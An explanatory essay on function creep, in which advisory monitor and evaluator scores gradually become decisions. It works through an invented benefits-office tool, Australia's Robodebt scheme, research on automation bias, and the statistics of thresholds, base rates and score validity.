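# Function creep when AI evaluators and monitors become decision makers

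## What function creep means for monitors and evaluators

Function creep is a gradual, little-noticed change in what people use a data system for, large enough that others could reasonably object to it. The best-known cases concern surveillance. In one, a parliament approved a police database for murder and rape, and officers then filled it with traces from burglaries. Function creep is less visible in scoring systems. An organisation brings in software to watch for problems or mark work, staff come to rely on the marks, and eventually the marks determine what happens to people, though nobody decided that they should.

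Monitors and evaluators are prone to function creep. A monitor watches people, decisions or the outputs of an AI model and flags cases for attention, as a bank's fraud alarm does. An evaluator scores people, work or AI models. Examples include software that marks essays and tests that rate a new AI model for dangerous abilities. Both kinds of system usually start out producing an advisory score, which should inform a decision someone else makes.

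### A definition and its parts

Hundreds of publications a year use the phrase "function creep", but Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found none that analysed it. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". Each part of this dense definition narrows what counts as function creep.

A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, and a fault or a slow server doesn't change that. A transformative change is a change in the kind of activity. For example, a benefits tool that checks claims undergoes a transformative change if it starts withholding payments, but not if it checks 12,000 claims a month instead of 10,000.

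Function creep can be "imperceptible" without being secret. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Markus Naarttijärvi, Verfassungsblog, 2022) traces an example in Sweden. In the early 1970s, Swedish law allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom the state could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. Committees in the late 1980s refused to extend the law. In 2007 the government gave the Security Service a far wider mandate and cited the old law as a precedent. The bill was public, but the change from a narrow exception to a general method went unacknowledged.

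"Therewith" means that contestability follows from the other parts of the definition. If nobody treats a change in kind as one, the people who would have had something to say about it never get the chance. A contestable change may still be a good one.

This also distinguishes function creep from ordinary innovation, which transforms systems all the time. In a longer abstract of the paper, Koops says the worry comes partly from the change and partly from the failure to acknowledge it as something that needs discussion. Two offices could therefore end up running identical tools with identical powers, one through innovation and the other through creep. The difference would lie in how each office got there, so inspecting the software would not reveal it.

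### One score in six roles

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month and buys a tool that compares the income each claimant declares with payroll records. The tool scores each claim from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to contain an error.

At first the office only records the score in a database. Nobody looks at it while the claim is open, but once a quarter an analyst uses the scores to estimate how much the office overpays.

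Then a manager decides that the score should *flag* claims. This requires a threshold, the score above which the office flags a case or takes some other action. She sets it at 80, which flags about 400 claims a month. Officers still handle all claims in order of arrival but look harder at the flagged ones. One belongs to a woman who changed jobs in the middle of the month, so she appears in two employers' records and seems to earn double. Her claim is a false positive, a flagged case without the feature the tool is looking for. The error does her little harm, since an officer sees the mistake in a minute.

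When a backlog builds up, the office sorts the queue by score, and the tool begins to *rank* claims, which affects whom officers scrutinise first and who waits. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a mild form of ranking. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a tool picks out possibly urgent items from around 2 million messages a month so that case managers can answer those first, and they still review the rest. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, went further with a tool it ran from 2015 to 2020. The tool sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave the riskier groups more scrutiny. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) quotes the Home Office's defence that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That may well have been accurate, but applications from certain nationalities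 were more likely to be refused and took longer. Palmiotto compares the problem to a hospital giving an urgent patient a green code instead of a red one.

Next the tool starts to recommend decisions. The screen shows "pay" or "refuse" beside each claim, and the officer clicks to confirm. The office can now calculate an override rate, the share of cases in which a human reviewer departs from the recommendation. If the tool recommends 400 refusals and officers pay 40 of those claims anyway, the override rate for refusals is 10%. A low rate is hard to interpret on its own, because it could mean that the tool is excellent or that officers have stopped checking. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined the entries for all 409 systems in the Canadian government's AI register and found several that highlight details for officers or propose the next step. It argues that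 such tools can narrow an officer's room for judgment even though the officer keeps formal authority, particularly where the advice lines up with performance targets. This is a plausible inference from the register entries, but the study did not observe officers at work.

In the fifth role, the score sets the *default*. Payment stops when a score passes 80 and resumes when an officer clears the file. The officer can still change the outcome, but only after payment has stopped. The woman with two employers goes without money until someone reaches her case.

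Finally, the refusal letter goes out without any officer seeing the claim. The threshold has become a gate, a point where a score alone lets something through or stops it. Some gates work in only one direction. Palmiotto reports that Norway's immigration directorate fully automates decisions on family immigration and citizenship applications when the answer is yes and leaves the other applications to a caseworker. Evaluators of AI models can also become gates, if a test result alone settles whether a company releases a model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies disclose which go/no-go decisions they reserve for people, and warns that formal human authorisation may not guarantee that a person actually makes the decision.

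A real system can have two of these roles at once. DWP's Advances model scores requests for advances, which are interim payments for people in urgent need who have claimed the benefit Universal Credit. Staff review requests that score above a threshold, as the legal magazine Counsel describes. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) says that reviewers get no risk rating, are not told that the model made the referral, and receive control cases mixed in with the high-risk ones. The model is therefore a fairly restrained flag for deciding whether a request is fraudulent. But the BBC, in *Universal Credit*, reported early in the model's use that payments stayed on hold until staff had dealt with the referral, so the flag was already the default for whether the claimant had money that week. Public Law Project (2024), a legal charity, alleged in a letter for the Work Rights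 Centre that some referrals of other Universal Credit claims also lead to suspended payments before any meaningful review. This is a claimant's allegation, not a finding.

A description of a score's role must therefore also name the outcome that the role concerns. How much a flag sways the reviewer's eventual decision is a separate question, which experiments can measure.

### New data uses, new subject areas and more authority

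People apply the term to at least three different changes.

One form of function creep is using existing data for a new purpose. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, drew on in-depth interviews and on the criminal records of 104 New Jersey residents, from public and private sources. Public agencies create such records to process criminal cases. Companies then turn them into background reports and risk scores that affect whether someone gets a job or a flat. Lageson found that some records were wrong or misleading, and that people could not find out what others contained. Many of those affected gave up trying to correct their records.

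Function creep can also mean applying the same function to a new subject area. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) describes Denmark's police DNA database, which opened in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes. The law did not let police register identified burglars, but it did let them register unidentified traces from any crime scene. Police on the island of Bornholm combined this provision with a new laboratory technique that could extract DNA from a cigarette butt, and early in 2001 a match led to a man whom they eventually charged with 44 burglaries and thefts. Other districts copied the method. By 2004 unidentified burglary profiles outnumbered all the other profiles in the database combined.

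Function creep matters most for monitors and evaluators when it gives them more authority over the outcome. In the invented benefits office, the tool uses the same data to answer the same question about the same claims in every role, and only the consequences of its answer change. A check on whether the office uses payroll data for an approved purpose would find nothing wrong at any stage.

Whether this counts as "function creep" is debatable. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) reserves the term for systems that expand beyond their original job. He proposes a separate concept for a system that shifts from supporting welfare recipients to controlling them while its purpose stays the same. Naarttijärvi similarly uses the term "safeguard rollbacks" for cases in which a surveillance power keeps its purpose but the protections around it weaken. This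 happens in the benefits office when a rule requires a second officer to sign every refusal and a later manager drops the rule because it slows the work.

Koops's wording covers these cases because it refers to a system's activity, not its purpose. The invented tool has the same purpose in all six roles, finding overpayments, but informing an officer and stopping a payment are different activities. Dedyaev's test, which asks whether the state or the recipient bears the burden of false positives, shows the difference. The tool's mistake about the woman with two employers took up a minute of an officer's time when the tool only flagged claims, but the same mistake left her without her rent money once a flag stopped payments by default.

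Authority can also grow without any change in the rules. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) separates formal authority from effective influence, and counts human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. Officers who have ninety seconds per claim hold formal authority but perhaps little effective influence. When authority grows this way, nobody chooses how much of it a recommendation should receive, which *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats as a separate choice from what the system recommends.

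### The objection that creep is normal

Kornweitz criticizes the term "function creep" in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute's lexicon of AI terms. Kornweitz argues that developers build face recognition and similar systems for customers to repurpose. Room for new functions is a core feature of these systems, so creep is the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems. Calling it a deviation implies that someone had the system under control and let that control lapse. It also ignores the question of who got to define the correct use.

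Privacy International's *The rise of the Surveillance Databases* describes the same openness in state databases, whose spread it attributes to modular, interoperable design that encourages repurposing. Mark Andrejevic made a similar point earlier in his book *Infoglut*, which Carrigan (2015) quotes in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*. Andrejevic wrote that the tools that find credit risks and disloyal phone customers also serve to track terrorists, which makes function creep "all but irresistible".

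In Kornweitz's hardest case, the mere possibility of a new function put people in danger, although no system had changed. The UN World Food Programme, which kept biometric data on aid recipients, announced a partnership with Palantir, a data analytics firm with ties to US intelligence. The Programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. Red Crescent workers in Syria still feared retribution from the Assad government, which might suspect them of supplying information to American agencies.

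Much of this seems right, and it is a strong objection to the view that a designer can fix a system's uses in advance. It is a weaker objection to Koops's definition, which doesn't require creep to be rare. A common process can still need a name. The Syrian case does fall outside the definition because no activity changed, but admitting that gap is probably better than stretching the term to cover every fear about future use.

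The objection is also weaker for authority than for data. Reusable data and general-purpose tools make new uses easy, but a payment stops when a score passes 80 only if someone has connected the score to the payment system, or set a target that officers can meet only by following the score. Bøge and Lauritsen deny that surveillance spreads by its own momentum, and their second case supports them. EU states agreed to link their police DNA databases by August 2011, but five years after that date the network was still only partly working because of incompatible software, differing DNA profiles and missing political majorities.

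Koops keeps the term because it is useful in argument. It shows that a change which looked like more of the same was a change of kind, and it calls for the debate that nobody held. It can also support specific demands. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for tracing AI agents in China to the people behind them, uses "function creep" for the drift from tracing under judicial oversight to routine administrative surveillance. On that basis it demands an independent oversight body, expiry dates on the power to trace, and published statistics. Treating creep as simply how these systems work would not have led to those demands so readily. The term's drawback is that it sounds judgmental. Bøge and Lauritsen avoid this by treating creep as neutral, and Koops's word "contestable" also leaves room for withholding judgment.

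### Changes that fall outside the term

A change of role that an organisation announces, tests and authorises is not function creep, even if it gives a score a lot of power. Suppose the benefits office publishes a plan to pay all claims that score under 10 without review, tries the rule on last year's claims, where it knows the right answers, and gets approval from its oversight body. Critics may think the plan reckless, but they have had a chance to say so. The office does, however, have to test the score in its new role, and evidence that the score worked well as a flag is not enough.

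Maintenance is not function creep either. DWP said in 2025 that it would retrain the Advances model to fit current fraud risks better, which would change the scores but not their role. The term also excludes a system that had the power to decide from its first day, even if that system is unjust or unlawful. A departure from a provider's declared purpose (a category with legal weight in the EU) is not always function creep, because an organisation can depart from it openly.

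Denmark's database is harder to classify. In 2005 parliament authorized the wider use by changing the law so that police could register burglars and most other people charged with crimes that carry prison sentences. But police districts had already made the practice routine over the previous four years, so members of parliament were deciding whether to stop something that already worked.

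## How a flag turns into an outcome

Managers at the benefits office in the example above gave the tool more power without changing its software. They did it by deciding who reviews a flagged claim, in what order, for how long, and what happens to the claimant in the meantime. Most of these decisions seem routine at the time.

### Procedures that add authority

The first step is to flag every claim that scores at or above a fixed threshold, such as 80. Claims that score 79 and 80 are almost equally likely to contain an error, but only the second gets a flag. An officer who sees the flag without the score can't tell a borderline claim from one that scored 99, and so can't see how uncertain the tool was. The threshold also reduces the score to a yes or no, which other software can act on without a person.

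Once the office sorts its queue by score, officers open the first files knowing that the tool rates them among the worst. On a busy day, they don't reach the claims at the bottom.

That wait makes the default important, because the office must either pay or withhold the money before anyone has read the claim. The default hardly matters if officers get to every claim within an hour, but it decides most outcomes if they get to only one in ten.

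Some offices also require officers to give a written reason when they override the tool, but not when they agree with it. Managers reasonably want a record of overrides, but the rule makes disagreeing take longer. Suppose agreeing takes five minutes and overriding takes fifteen. An officer who must clear 60 claims in a seven-hour day would need 300 of the 420 minutes just to agree with the tool every time. Each override adds ten minutes, so the remaining 120 minutes allow at most twelve overrides, or 20% of cases, whatever the files contain. Fear of being blamed for a wrong override could reduce the number further.

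Shorter reviews limit what an officer can check. With half an hour, she can ring an employer and ask about a payslip, but with three minutes she only has time to read the summary on her screen. That summary draws on the same data as the flag, so her agreement adds almost no independent evidence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, plus enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. An officer with three minutes can still intervene, but she has lost most of her ability to sense whether the flag is right.

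If staff confirm 97% of recommendations, their review can seem unnecessary and the figures appear to support removing the officer, although the time limits and paperwork may have produced much of that agreement. Once the officer is gone, the people who write the rules and set the threshold decide every case in advance. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift of discretion from individual officials to software in systems whose rules programmers write by hand.

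### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose an office gets 650 flags a day and has four reviewers who each work seven hours, for a total of 28 hours. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, the team can review 56 cases a day, about 9% of the flags, and the other 594 get the default outcome.

The office has few options. Reviewing every flag properly would take 325 hours a day, or 47 reviewers. Spreading the existing four reviewers across all the flags would leave about two and a half minutes per case. Raising the threshold until only 56 cases a day exceed it would match the staff's capacity but would miss errors that score lower. If the office does none of these, the backlog grows by 594 cases a day and reaches nearly 12,000 after 20 working days, and the default applies to those cases while they wait.

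The cost of missed reviews falls on the office's budget if it pays unreviewed claims by default. But if it withholds payment by default, the score alone has stopped 594 payments in a day, even though the office can truthfully say that trained staff review flagged claims.

Sorting the queue by score makes the second case worse. If the score is at all accurate, the flagged claims just above the threshold are the most likely to be false positives, and sorting puts them last. The people a reviewer would be most likely to clear are then the least likely to get a review.

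The queue also distorts the override rate. Suppose reviewers reverse 28 of the 56 cases they examine. They have overridden half of what they reviewed but only 4% of what the tool flagged. A manager who reports the 4% could present it as proof of accuracy, when the half that failed on inspection suggests a serious problem with the tool. (The 56 highest-scoring cases aren't a random sample, so the error rate among the rest could be higher still.)

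### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made this kind of change on a national scale. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, used tax records to claim back benefits it said it had overpaid. Catherine Holmes led the public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces the overview of the inquiry's report in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

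The department had for years compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office, and it treated a mismatch as a flag. Each year, staff reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply more specific pay records. The department raised a debt only after these steps, if at all.

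Under Robodebt, the employer's figure could establish the debt without any of those checks. The department wrote to people telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If someone didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly across the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often a whole year. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the system raised a debt, potentially with a 10% penalty.

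But benefit law used a person's actual income in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, A$13,000 in all, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly declares no income while on benefits. Averaging assigns her A$500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 each time she claimed.

The department had good reason to expect that the default would settle most cases. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some letters went to old addresses, and staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In September 2016 the department nevertheless expanded from a limited release to around 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week, the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404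 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Automation surely explains the scale of the harm, but it explains the error less convincingly. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an official account of the inquiries, lists a manual programme as the scheme's first version, and its staff also relied on tax data to raise a debt when nobody responded. An officer who followed that rule would have sent the student the same wrong bill. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* comes closer to the underlying change, pointing to a shift in how the department found facts and in the quality of the information it would use to decide. The department had once treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate,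 but under the scheme it treated one as sufficient evidence of a debt.

Koops's definition of function creep requires a change in kind to go unacknowledged, so Robodebt is an awkward case because a Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015. But the proposal before ministers did not mention income averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would stay the same. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. The change therefore did go unacknowledged, though partly through concealment and not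 only through gradual drift.

Outside reviews corrected individual debts but left the practice of averaging income in place. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set debts aside because averaging could not prove what someone had earned. The department then recalculated those people's debts from other evidence and went on averaging everyone else's income. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report accepted that the system applied the law accurately, and ministers cited it against critics for the next two years. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. The government announced in November that it would stop relying on such data alone, and the Federal Court, in a case called Amato, also declared that the data was not enough to establish a debt.

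The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) reports that the government asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. It had recovered around A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government promised to withdraw the debts and refund the money, and it paid a further A$112 million to settle a class action. Documents uncovered by the Royal Commission then supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) replaced the earlier settlement orders and approved up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. The last payments are projected to go out by the end of July 2028.

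SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. The government had promised that the wider budget package would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

### How reviewers respond to automated advice

Robodebt mostly bypassed reviewers. Where reviewers remain and have time to think, they may still follow a wrong flag even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

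In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how a computer aid affected 80 students on a simulated flight task. The students had to watch a set of gauges and respond to certain events. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told this half that the aid was very reliable but imperfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

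The experiment separates two errors that matter in any office with a monitor. People miss problems the system has not flagged, and they act on flags that are wrong. A benefits office that reviews only flagged claims will never find errors of the first kind.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists put mammograms in the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time. These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how well the same radiologists would have done alone.

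Advice from language models can have a similar effect. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group with error-free advice. Some of that gap may reflect the loss of correct help on three cases, but the doctors still missed some of the planted errors despite their training.

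Adding a second person may not help either. In a later flight experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong directions. Accountability did help in another of their experiments, but the effect depended on what people were accountable for. Participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. An office that holds staff accountable for the number of cases they close shouldn't expect the same benefit.

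People also rely too little on good advice. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They seemed to lose more trust in the model than in a person after seeing similar mistakes. In a follow-up, participants were far more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays. The predictions were more accurate than most of the radiologists, but access to them did not improve diagnosis on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

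An office can't infer from a laboratory result how much its own reviewers rely on a score, because that depends on which errors they have seen the system make, how much they can change and what their managers measure.

### Measuring a score's influence

The override rate is the obvious measure, and most offices could calculate it from existing records, but a low rate could mean either that the score is accurate or that staff defer to it.

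Suppose two offices each flag 100 claims, and officers in both refuse 90 and pay 10, an override rate of 10%. If the same officers had examined the same claims without the flags, those in the first office would have refused 88, because the errors were plain from the files, while those in the second would have refused 30. The flags therefore led to 2 more refusals in the first office and 60 more in the second.

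Score influence captures this difference. It is the chance of an adverse outcome when the reviewer sees the flag, minus the chance when the flag is hidden:

Score influence = P(adverse outcome, flag shown) − P(adverse outcome, flag hidden)

The figure is 2 percentage points in the first office and 60 in the second. An office has to estimate it from groups of comparable claims, because no officer can judge the same claim afresh both with and without the flag.

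The most reliable way to measure a flag's influence is to hide it at random. Suppose a benefits office takes the 400 claims flagged in a month and shows officers the flag on 200 of them, chosen by lottery. Officers review all 400 and refuse 120 of the claims with a visible flag (60%) and 50 of those with a hidden flag (25%). Seeing the flag therefore raises the refusal rate by an estimated 35 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. Because the claims were divided by lottery, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average.

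The office must treat claims with hidden and visible flags the same in every other way. If hidden-flag claims also move down the queue or get a shorter review, the result mixes the effect of seeing the flag with the effect of less attention. The test also covers only claims that reach a reviewer. In the office with 650 flags a day, reviewers might ignore the flag, and the test would show no influence, while the default payment hold still stopped the 594 payments that nobody had examined. That office would need a second experiment that randomly switches off the hold.

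A large influence is not necessarily bad. The 35 points could be real errors that officers would otherwise have missed, or valid claims that they would otherwise have paid. To find out, the office has to investigate a sample from both groups thoroughly enough to establish the right answers, then compare the groups' mistakes as well as their refusals.

If an office can't or won't hide flags, it can compare cases just above and just below the threshold, which economists call regression discontinuity. Claims scoring 79 and 80 should be nearly identical apart from the flag. If officers refuse 22% of the claims just below the line and 48% of those just above it, the 26-point jump is an estimate of the flag's influence. Field studies of judges have used both methods.

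The threshold comparison needs no experiment, but an office can easily break the conditions it depends on. The flag must be the only thing that changes at a score of 80. If crossing the line also stops payment or sends the claim to a specialist team, the jump includes those effects. Staff must not be able to nudge a score across the line, because the claims on either side would then differ. Officers must not see the score, since a 79 may worry them almost as much as a flag and make the jump look too small. Even when these conditions hold, the estimate applies only to borderline claims. A flag might sway officers a great deal at 80, where the file is unclear, and hardly at all at 99, where they would have refused the claim anyway.

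## Why a score that works for monitoring can fail for deciding

An office can know how much influence a score has without knowing whether that influence is justified. People who design educational and psychological tests have dealt with this problem for decades, because schools and employers often use existing tests for new purposes.

### Evidence for each use

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME, 2014), the main US reference on testing, calls it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test", because evidence can only support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. Evidence that a maths test places pupils in the right course doesn't show that a school can use the test to hold pupils back a year or to judge their teachers. Anyone who wants to use the scores in a way that hasn't been validated must justify the new use and,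 if necessary, collect new evidence.

AERA, APA and NCME give the example of a school district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away the low scorers. The test may accurately predict which children will do well there. But the low scorers might be the children who would gain most from going, in which case the district is excluding the wrong ones. The district would need to know how low scorers do with and without kindergarten, which it can't learn from more evidence that the scores predict performance.

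Much of this thinking comes from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that general evidence about what a score means may not be enough for an applied use. That use also needs evidence that the score is relevant to its purpose and that the benefits of using it there outweigh the drawbacks. Messick counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. But a harmful consequence counts against validity only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement, as when poor readers fail a maths test because the questions are wordy, and other harms are a matter for policy.

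Some measurement specialists object that Messick's definition combines what a score means with whether anyone should use it. Michael Kane makes the two easier to separate by asking the user to write out every step from the score to the decision and then look for evidence for each step. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies Kane's method to machine learning and adopts three conditions for basing a decision on a score: the decision rule must reflect the benefits and drawbacks of acting, treat relevant groups fairly, and have no worse side effects than the alternatives. Interpreting the score correctly does not by itself satisfy any of these conditions.

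ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, shows how a score can support one use but not another. When researchers rebuilt the test with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Someone could therefore rely on the original scores to choose the better of two models, but not to guarantee a maximum error rate, because the scores were poor evidence of how often any model would go wrong.

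*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the more a claim asserts, the more evidence it needs. If an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it can probably answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The same result is much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, since reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability.

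A review by Bean and colleagues, summarised in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), found that slightly under half of the AI benchmarks it covered came with no argument or data showing that they measured the intended concept. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). That paper asks developers to state what decision a score should inform before they interpret a difference between scores.

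An AI judge can be consistent without measuring what it is meant to measure. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested language models that judge other models' answers. Two judges in commercial use gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, but the order of the answers strongly biased them. Agreement with people can also mislead. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simple model that used only the surface form of answers, and it matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a common test set for AI judges. These weaknesses become more serious when developers let such judges select which models go forward.

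### One correct flag in four

Suppose a version of the benefits office's tool looks for fraud in 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. The base rate (the share of cases that have the feature the tool looks for) is therefore 2%. The tool flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

The tool therefore flags 650 claims, 160 fraudulent and 490 honest, so only about one flag in four is right. It wrongly flags just 5% of honest claims, but there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so these errors outnumber the frauds it catches.

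In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of fraudulent claims that the tool flags and f the share of honest claims that it flags:

P(fraud, given a flag) = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The same tool would be right about 64% of the time when it flagged a claim if the base rate of fraud were 10%, but only about 7% of the time if it were 0.5%. An office therefore can't assume that a tool's flags will be as reliable for its own claimants as they were elsewhere. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a formula for converting a model's probabilities from one base rate to another, but it holds only if fraudulent claims look the same in both places and honest claims do too.

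About one in four flagged claims is fraudulent, which is a good rate for choosing whom to check. If officers picked 650 claims at random, they would find about 13 frauds, but by checking the 650 flagged claims they find 160. Honest claimants lose little if an officer reads their file and clears it. But if a flag stops payment, 490 honest people lose their income.

The tool's overall accuracy does not show this problem. The tool classifies 9,470 of the 10,000 claims correctly, which is 94.7%, but one that never flagged anything would score 98%. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that judging a model by its accuracy amounts to assuming that a false positive and a miss are equally bad.

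### How costs set the threshold

Call the cost of a false positive C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN, and let p be the probability that a particular claim is fraudulent. If the office acts on the claim, it has a 1 − p chance of acting against an honest person, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

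which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If an unnecessary check costs 1 unit and a missed fraud costs 20, a claim is worth checking when its probability of fraud is above 1/21, or about 5%. The average for flagged claims is 25%, well above that threshold. Checking all 650 flagged claims costs 490 units in unnecessary checks, while ignoring them would cost 3,200 in missed fraud.

Now suppose the office begins to stop payments. A false positive costs 40 units because an honest claimant may miss her rent, so the threshold rises to 40/60, or about 67%. Stopping all 650 payments would cost 19,600 units, six times as much as the fraud it would prevent. Keeping the old threshold would therefore be an error, even though the model and the accuracy of its scores haven't changed.

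This simple version assigns no cost to correct decisions, although an officer's time costs the same whether or not the claim is fraudulent. Elkan derives a general rule that includes this cost. Here, it raises the threshold for checking only slightly, from 1/21 to 1/20.

Choosing the costs is harder. The figure of 40 is a judgment about how bad it is to leave someone without money, and it can't be derived from claims data. An office that counted only its own budget might put the figure near zero, because the claimant bears most of the loss. Sometimes nobody chooses the costs, and the software applies its default threshold. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that the default is 50% and warns that this is most likely wrong for the task at hand. In the benefits office, 50%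 would be far too high for a check and too low for stopping a payment.

The 25% is also only an average. Some claims near the top of the scale may be more than 67% likely to be fraudulent, and the office could stop payment on those alone. To do so, it would need probabilities it can trust, which it never needed for monitoring. (A score of 80 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of fraud.)

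*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) separates decisions with a fixed quota from decisions about each case independently. When officers have time for 56 files, the tool only has to put the claims in roughly the right order. When the office is deciding whether to stop one woman's payment, it needs to know whether the chance of fraud is 40% or 70%. A model can rank claims well and still get these probabilities wrong. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a common type of model, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1.

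### When the score predicts something else

So far we have assumed that the tool predicts fraud itself. But models learn from records, and the records may contain only a proxy, something related to what the office cares about.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. At the large hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the extra-care programme, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th.

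The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

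An insurer could reasonably have used the original score to plan its budget, but it failed as a measure of who needed help. Testing how well the score predicted costs would not have revealed this problem.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose finding such gaps in evaluations of generative AI by separating the broad concept people have in mind, its precise definition, the instrument, and the measurements it produces. The same exercise is useful in the benefits office. The concept there is fraud, which requires intent, but the tool may have learned from a database of overpayments, many of them honest mistakes. This hardly matters when an officer reviews each flagged file, because she can tell a mistake from a lie, but if a flag leads straight to a penalty, people can be punished for honest mistakes.

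### How decisions distort the records

An office can check its tool by comparing the flags with what investigations find. This becomes harder once the flags determine which claims officers investigate.

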